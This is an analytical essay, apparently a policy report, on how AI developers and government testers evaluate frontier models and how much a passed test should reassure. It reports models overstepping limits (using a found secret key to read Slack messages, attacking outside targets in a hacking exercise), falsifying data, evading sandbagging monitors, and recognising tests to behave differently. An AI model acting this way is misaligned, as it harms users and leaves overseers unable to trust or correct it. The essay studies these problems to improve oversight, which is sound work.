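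Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, but none met the other seven. For example, no report gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong. The grading is a bit harsh, because Reed and his co-authors had helped to write the standard and the developers had published their reports before it came out. But developers could fix many of the gaps in their reports by copying each other's best reports.

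### Pass marks

Testers should choose a pass mark before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick one that the model happens to meet. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that a model can't give expert help with laboratory problems, while a higher score means only that the model needs more testing. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it would probably fail at the real work too, but one that passes might still be useless in a laboratory.

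OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its alignment tests mainly as improvements on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model ran into a barrier, such as an access error, while doing office work. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. This is a big improvement, but without a pass mark, readers can't tell whether 19 per cent is low enough. It may be, since the stakes were mostly low and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards.

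Anthropic also relied on a comparison when it assessed Claude Opus 5. It judged that the model posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Such a comparison saves work, but any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Developers can also change a pass mark between one model and the next. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision told readers what had changed. The accounts failed to disclose 64 per cent of the material changes, or 30 per cent if vague mentions count as disclosure. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to disclose 70 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened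 a commitment.

An AI system helped with the coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, this year's pass mark may not be the same as last year's. Developers can easily show every change by publishing a marked-up copy, as Anthropic has done for each revision of its main framework since version 2.2.

### Versions, comparisons and failures

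Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, in only six hours. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. The fix may have worked, but the only public evidence was OpenAI's own statement. An adequate report would identify the tested and final versions and list any safeguards that nobody outside the company had tested.

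McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. They mention that on two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed them had also made the model slightly less capable. So a version without safeguards doesn't always show the most a model can do.

Scores also mean little without a human comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and perhaps matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favours Gemini. Even so, readers of Google's report could learn that Gemini had improved, but not that it was roughly as good as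 an expert.

OpenAI's report on Astra is better than most at describing failures. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff with Astra doing the work, and it describes four cases in which Astra overstepped. In one, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI also logs changes to the report. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly. Corrections like this are a good sign, since any large set of tests will contain mistakes.

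Developers should also state in their reports when new evidence has made them less sure. Anthropic did this in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, where it mentioned its "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cyber evaluations.

### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails in a share p of trials, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So if testers see no failures in 300 trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't conclude that it is zero. When there are no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

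The report on Astra includes results from UK AISI and Apollo Research, with the number of runs behind them. The upper limits in this table are calculations from those numbers:

| Test | Failures | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: falsifying data in a research task | 17 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Apollo: the same task, with the harm from false data explained | 0 in 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |
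| UK AISI: attacking outside targets when the rules don't mention the internet | 60 in 499 | 12% | 15% |
| UK AISI: the same, when the rules more clearly forbid internet use | 2 in 500 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The last two rows come from the same simulated hacking exercise with different wording, but their rates differ by a factor of 30. The 29.2 per cent that UK AISI reported later that month presumably came from another version of the exercise. Someone who saw only one of these three figures could badly misjudge the model, so a report has to give the test conditions along with the rate.

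The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 10 times. If the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have learned about as much as they would from 30 trials, and the upper limit after no failures is 9.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

It also assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did. Astra never went beyond its target in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard hacking problems, so the result is limited evidence about other situations.

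A very low failure rate can still produce many failures if a model is used often enough. If people ran a model a million times a day on tasks like Apollo's, a failure rate of 0.015 per cent would mean 150 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were mislabelled spreadsheets, but not if they were attacks on hospitals.

### How much a pass should reassure

How much a pass tells us depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous models that a test identifies. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test wrongly fails 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented:

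| | Test catches 70% | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 70 | 30 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 70 |
| Harmless models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 3.4% | 7.6% |

Each model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test. Passing the better test cuts that chance to about 3 per cent, while passing the worse one barely changes it.

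Outsiders would also struggle to tell the two tests apart, because most models pass both. In a programme with 40 evaluations, roughly the number CAISI had announced by May 2026, we would expect about 35 passes with the better test and 37 with the worse one. So the public can't learn much about how good the tests are from the number of evaluations or the pass rate.

If two testers each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91 per cent, and a model that passes both has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. But adding the second tester nearly doubles false alarms, and the gain in detection is smaller if both testers use similar methods, since they will tend to miss the same dangerous models.

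### Weak elicitation

A test with poor elicitation has a low catch rate because a model may not show the testers the dangerous things it can do. McCaslin and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that tools, better prompting and similar techniques could each raise a model's score to rival that of a significantly larger model. In one of their invented examples, a model scores 47.3 per cent under standard conditions, but 63.7 per cent with extra software support, more time and the best of five attempts. If models scoring above 60 per cent had to be tested further, this one would be cleared if it were tested only under standard conditions.

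The format of a test can also hide an ability. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a virology test with one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent. Reed and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

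Results can also change with how long a model reasons before it acts. On the test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the system card reports a failure rate of 55.4 per cent for Sol at its highest reasoning setting, whereas OpenAI's launch page gave 48 per cent. The difference is modest, but a tester who used only a low setting could miss a rarer behaviour.

Testers also have limited time, whereas criminals can keep trying for months after release. Apollo had three days with Astra, including only two with fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read.

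### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test. Testers usually measure this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. The share rose to 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

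These figures probably understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything down. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention this. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, Astra could evade monitors built to detect this.

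Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models that don't recognise they are being tested, and none of those that do. If half of dangerous models recognise the test, the overall catch rate falls to 35 per cent, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 3.4 to 7.1 per cent. This example is pessimistic, since Apollo's 50.6 per cent is a share of one model's runs, and a model can mention a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

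More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra mentioned being in a test in only 9.6 per cent of runs, though the rate in the original work was 0.76 per cent. Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on this kind of work, although the models may have recognised some tests without saying so.

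Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's hacking exercise was a simulation, and it may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real. UK AISI says this would make the attacks notably weaker evidence of what Astra would do outside a test. But it adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

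### Coverage, catch rate and action

For a whole programme, a simple formula gives the share of dangerous models that it stops:

share stopped = coverage × catch rate × chance of action

Coverage is the share of dangerous models that testers get before release. The catch rate is the share of those that the testers identify. The chance of action is how often somebody then fixes the model or keeps it off the market. The formula is only an illustration, and so are the inputs in this comparison of a voluntary scheme with a mandate:

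| | Voluntary scheme | Mandate with poorer access |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Catch rate | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of action | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share of dangerous models stopped | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Out of 100 dangerous models, the voluntary scheme would test 90, identify 63 and stop about 50. The mandate would test all 100, identify 50 and stop about 48. The mandate's lower catch rate reflects the untested claim that developers share less when the law forces them to.

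The voluntary scheme's lead is tiny. It would lose it if its coverage fell below 0.85, its catch rate below 0.66 or its chance of action below 0.75. The mandate would also take the lead if its own catch rate rose above 0.53. Larger changes have these effects:

| Change | Voluntary scheme | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of dangerous models are open-weight, and only the mandate covers them | 0.40 | 0.48 |
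| Developers in the voluntary scheme act on 70% of warnings, not 80% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| The law gives testers access as good as volunteers would | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Models recognise more tests, which halves both catch rates | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| A tenth of models under the mandate are released before testers finish | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The first of these changes is realistic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on people briefed on the White House's unpublished framework, reports that the framework excludes open models. According to Axios, the framework also doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so developers may disagree about which of their closed models it covers. A company's staff would have limited access to a model during the government's review, which gives developers a reason not to submit one.

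Participation can also be high while coverage of dangerous models is low. Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous, and developers submit 90 models but hold back four of the dangerous ones. Participation is 90 per cent, but coverage of dangerous models is only 60 per cent, and the voluntary scheme stops 34 per cent of them instead of 50 per cent.

The chance that a company will act is even harder to estimate from what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could release a dangerous model because a rival had already released a similar one.

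The formula counts every dangerous model equally, although one model might cause far more harm than all the others. It leaves out false alarms, which cost developers money and may lead them to dismiss warnings. It also leaves out harm during development and the possibility that developers take more care because they expect a test.

A voluntary scheme could outperform a mandate and still be inadequate. If developers built 30 frontier models a year and a tenth were dangerous, both schemes in the example would let through about one and a half dangerous models each year. That might be acceptable if the danger were moderate fraud, but not if it were a pandemic.

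### Measuring a programme

Coverage is the easiest factor to measure. The programme could publish a list of the models it expects to test, much as EPA listed high-volume chemicals before it asked for volunteers, and later record which ones it tested and when. It could also test a sample of the remaining models after release to find out whether developers were withholding dangerous models from testing.

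The catch rate is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous models. To estimate it, developers could train 20 models to have a known dangerous ability or habit, mix them with ordinary models and see how many the testers identify. If they identified 14, the estimated catch rate would be 70 per cent, though with so few models the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

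Another method is to have two teams examine the same model separately. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. Team A found six of team B's 10 flaws, which suggests that it catches about 60 per cent of all flaws. If its 12 flaws are about 60 per cent of the total, the model probably has about 20, of which the two teams found 16. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, because it leaves out those that neither team is able to find.

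Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of the number and quality of audits, and make the results public. They also want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming tests the company has chosen.

To estimate the chance that a developer acts on a warning, the programme would need to record every serious finding and the developer's response. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one encouraging case, but a few cases can't establish a rate. Even if developers had acted on eight out of ten warnings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, which includes the values for both schemes in the example. Real data would be much too thin to distinguish 0.50 from 0.48, though they could still reveal a programme that stops almost nothing.

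### A checklist of public evidence

The people running a programme should decide what counts as failure before they collect the evidence, just as testers should fix a pass mark in advance. The checklist compares what the public would need with what CAISI, the White House's framework and UK AISI publish. If an item is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the programme is failing, because the testers may have good unpublished evidence.

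| Factor | Public evidence needed | What would count as failure | What US programmes publish | What UK AISI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A list of eligible models, with the dates of each test and release | Developers release eligible models untested, or the programme leaves out a risky group such as open models | CAISI has given a total number of evaluations but no list; participants in the White House's framework needn't say that they took part | Selected evaluations |
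| Catch rate: quality of tests | A report on each model with the seven items listed earlier | Outside experts can't judge or repeat the test | CAISI had stopped reporting on particular systems by August 2026; the framework doesn't require anyone to publish results | Findings on some models, partly through developers' own reports |
| Catch rate: missed dangers | Results from planted faults and second teams, and a record of incidents involving models that passed | Testers miss more than a limit set in advance | No catch rate in CAISI's summary of its work | Limitations of particular tests, but no overall catch rate |
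| Chance of action | Every serious finding, the developer's response and a retest of any fix | A developer releases a model with a serious problem that nobody has fixed or retested | No count of evaluations that led a developer to change something | Individual cases, such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak |
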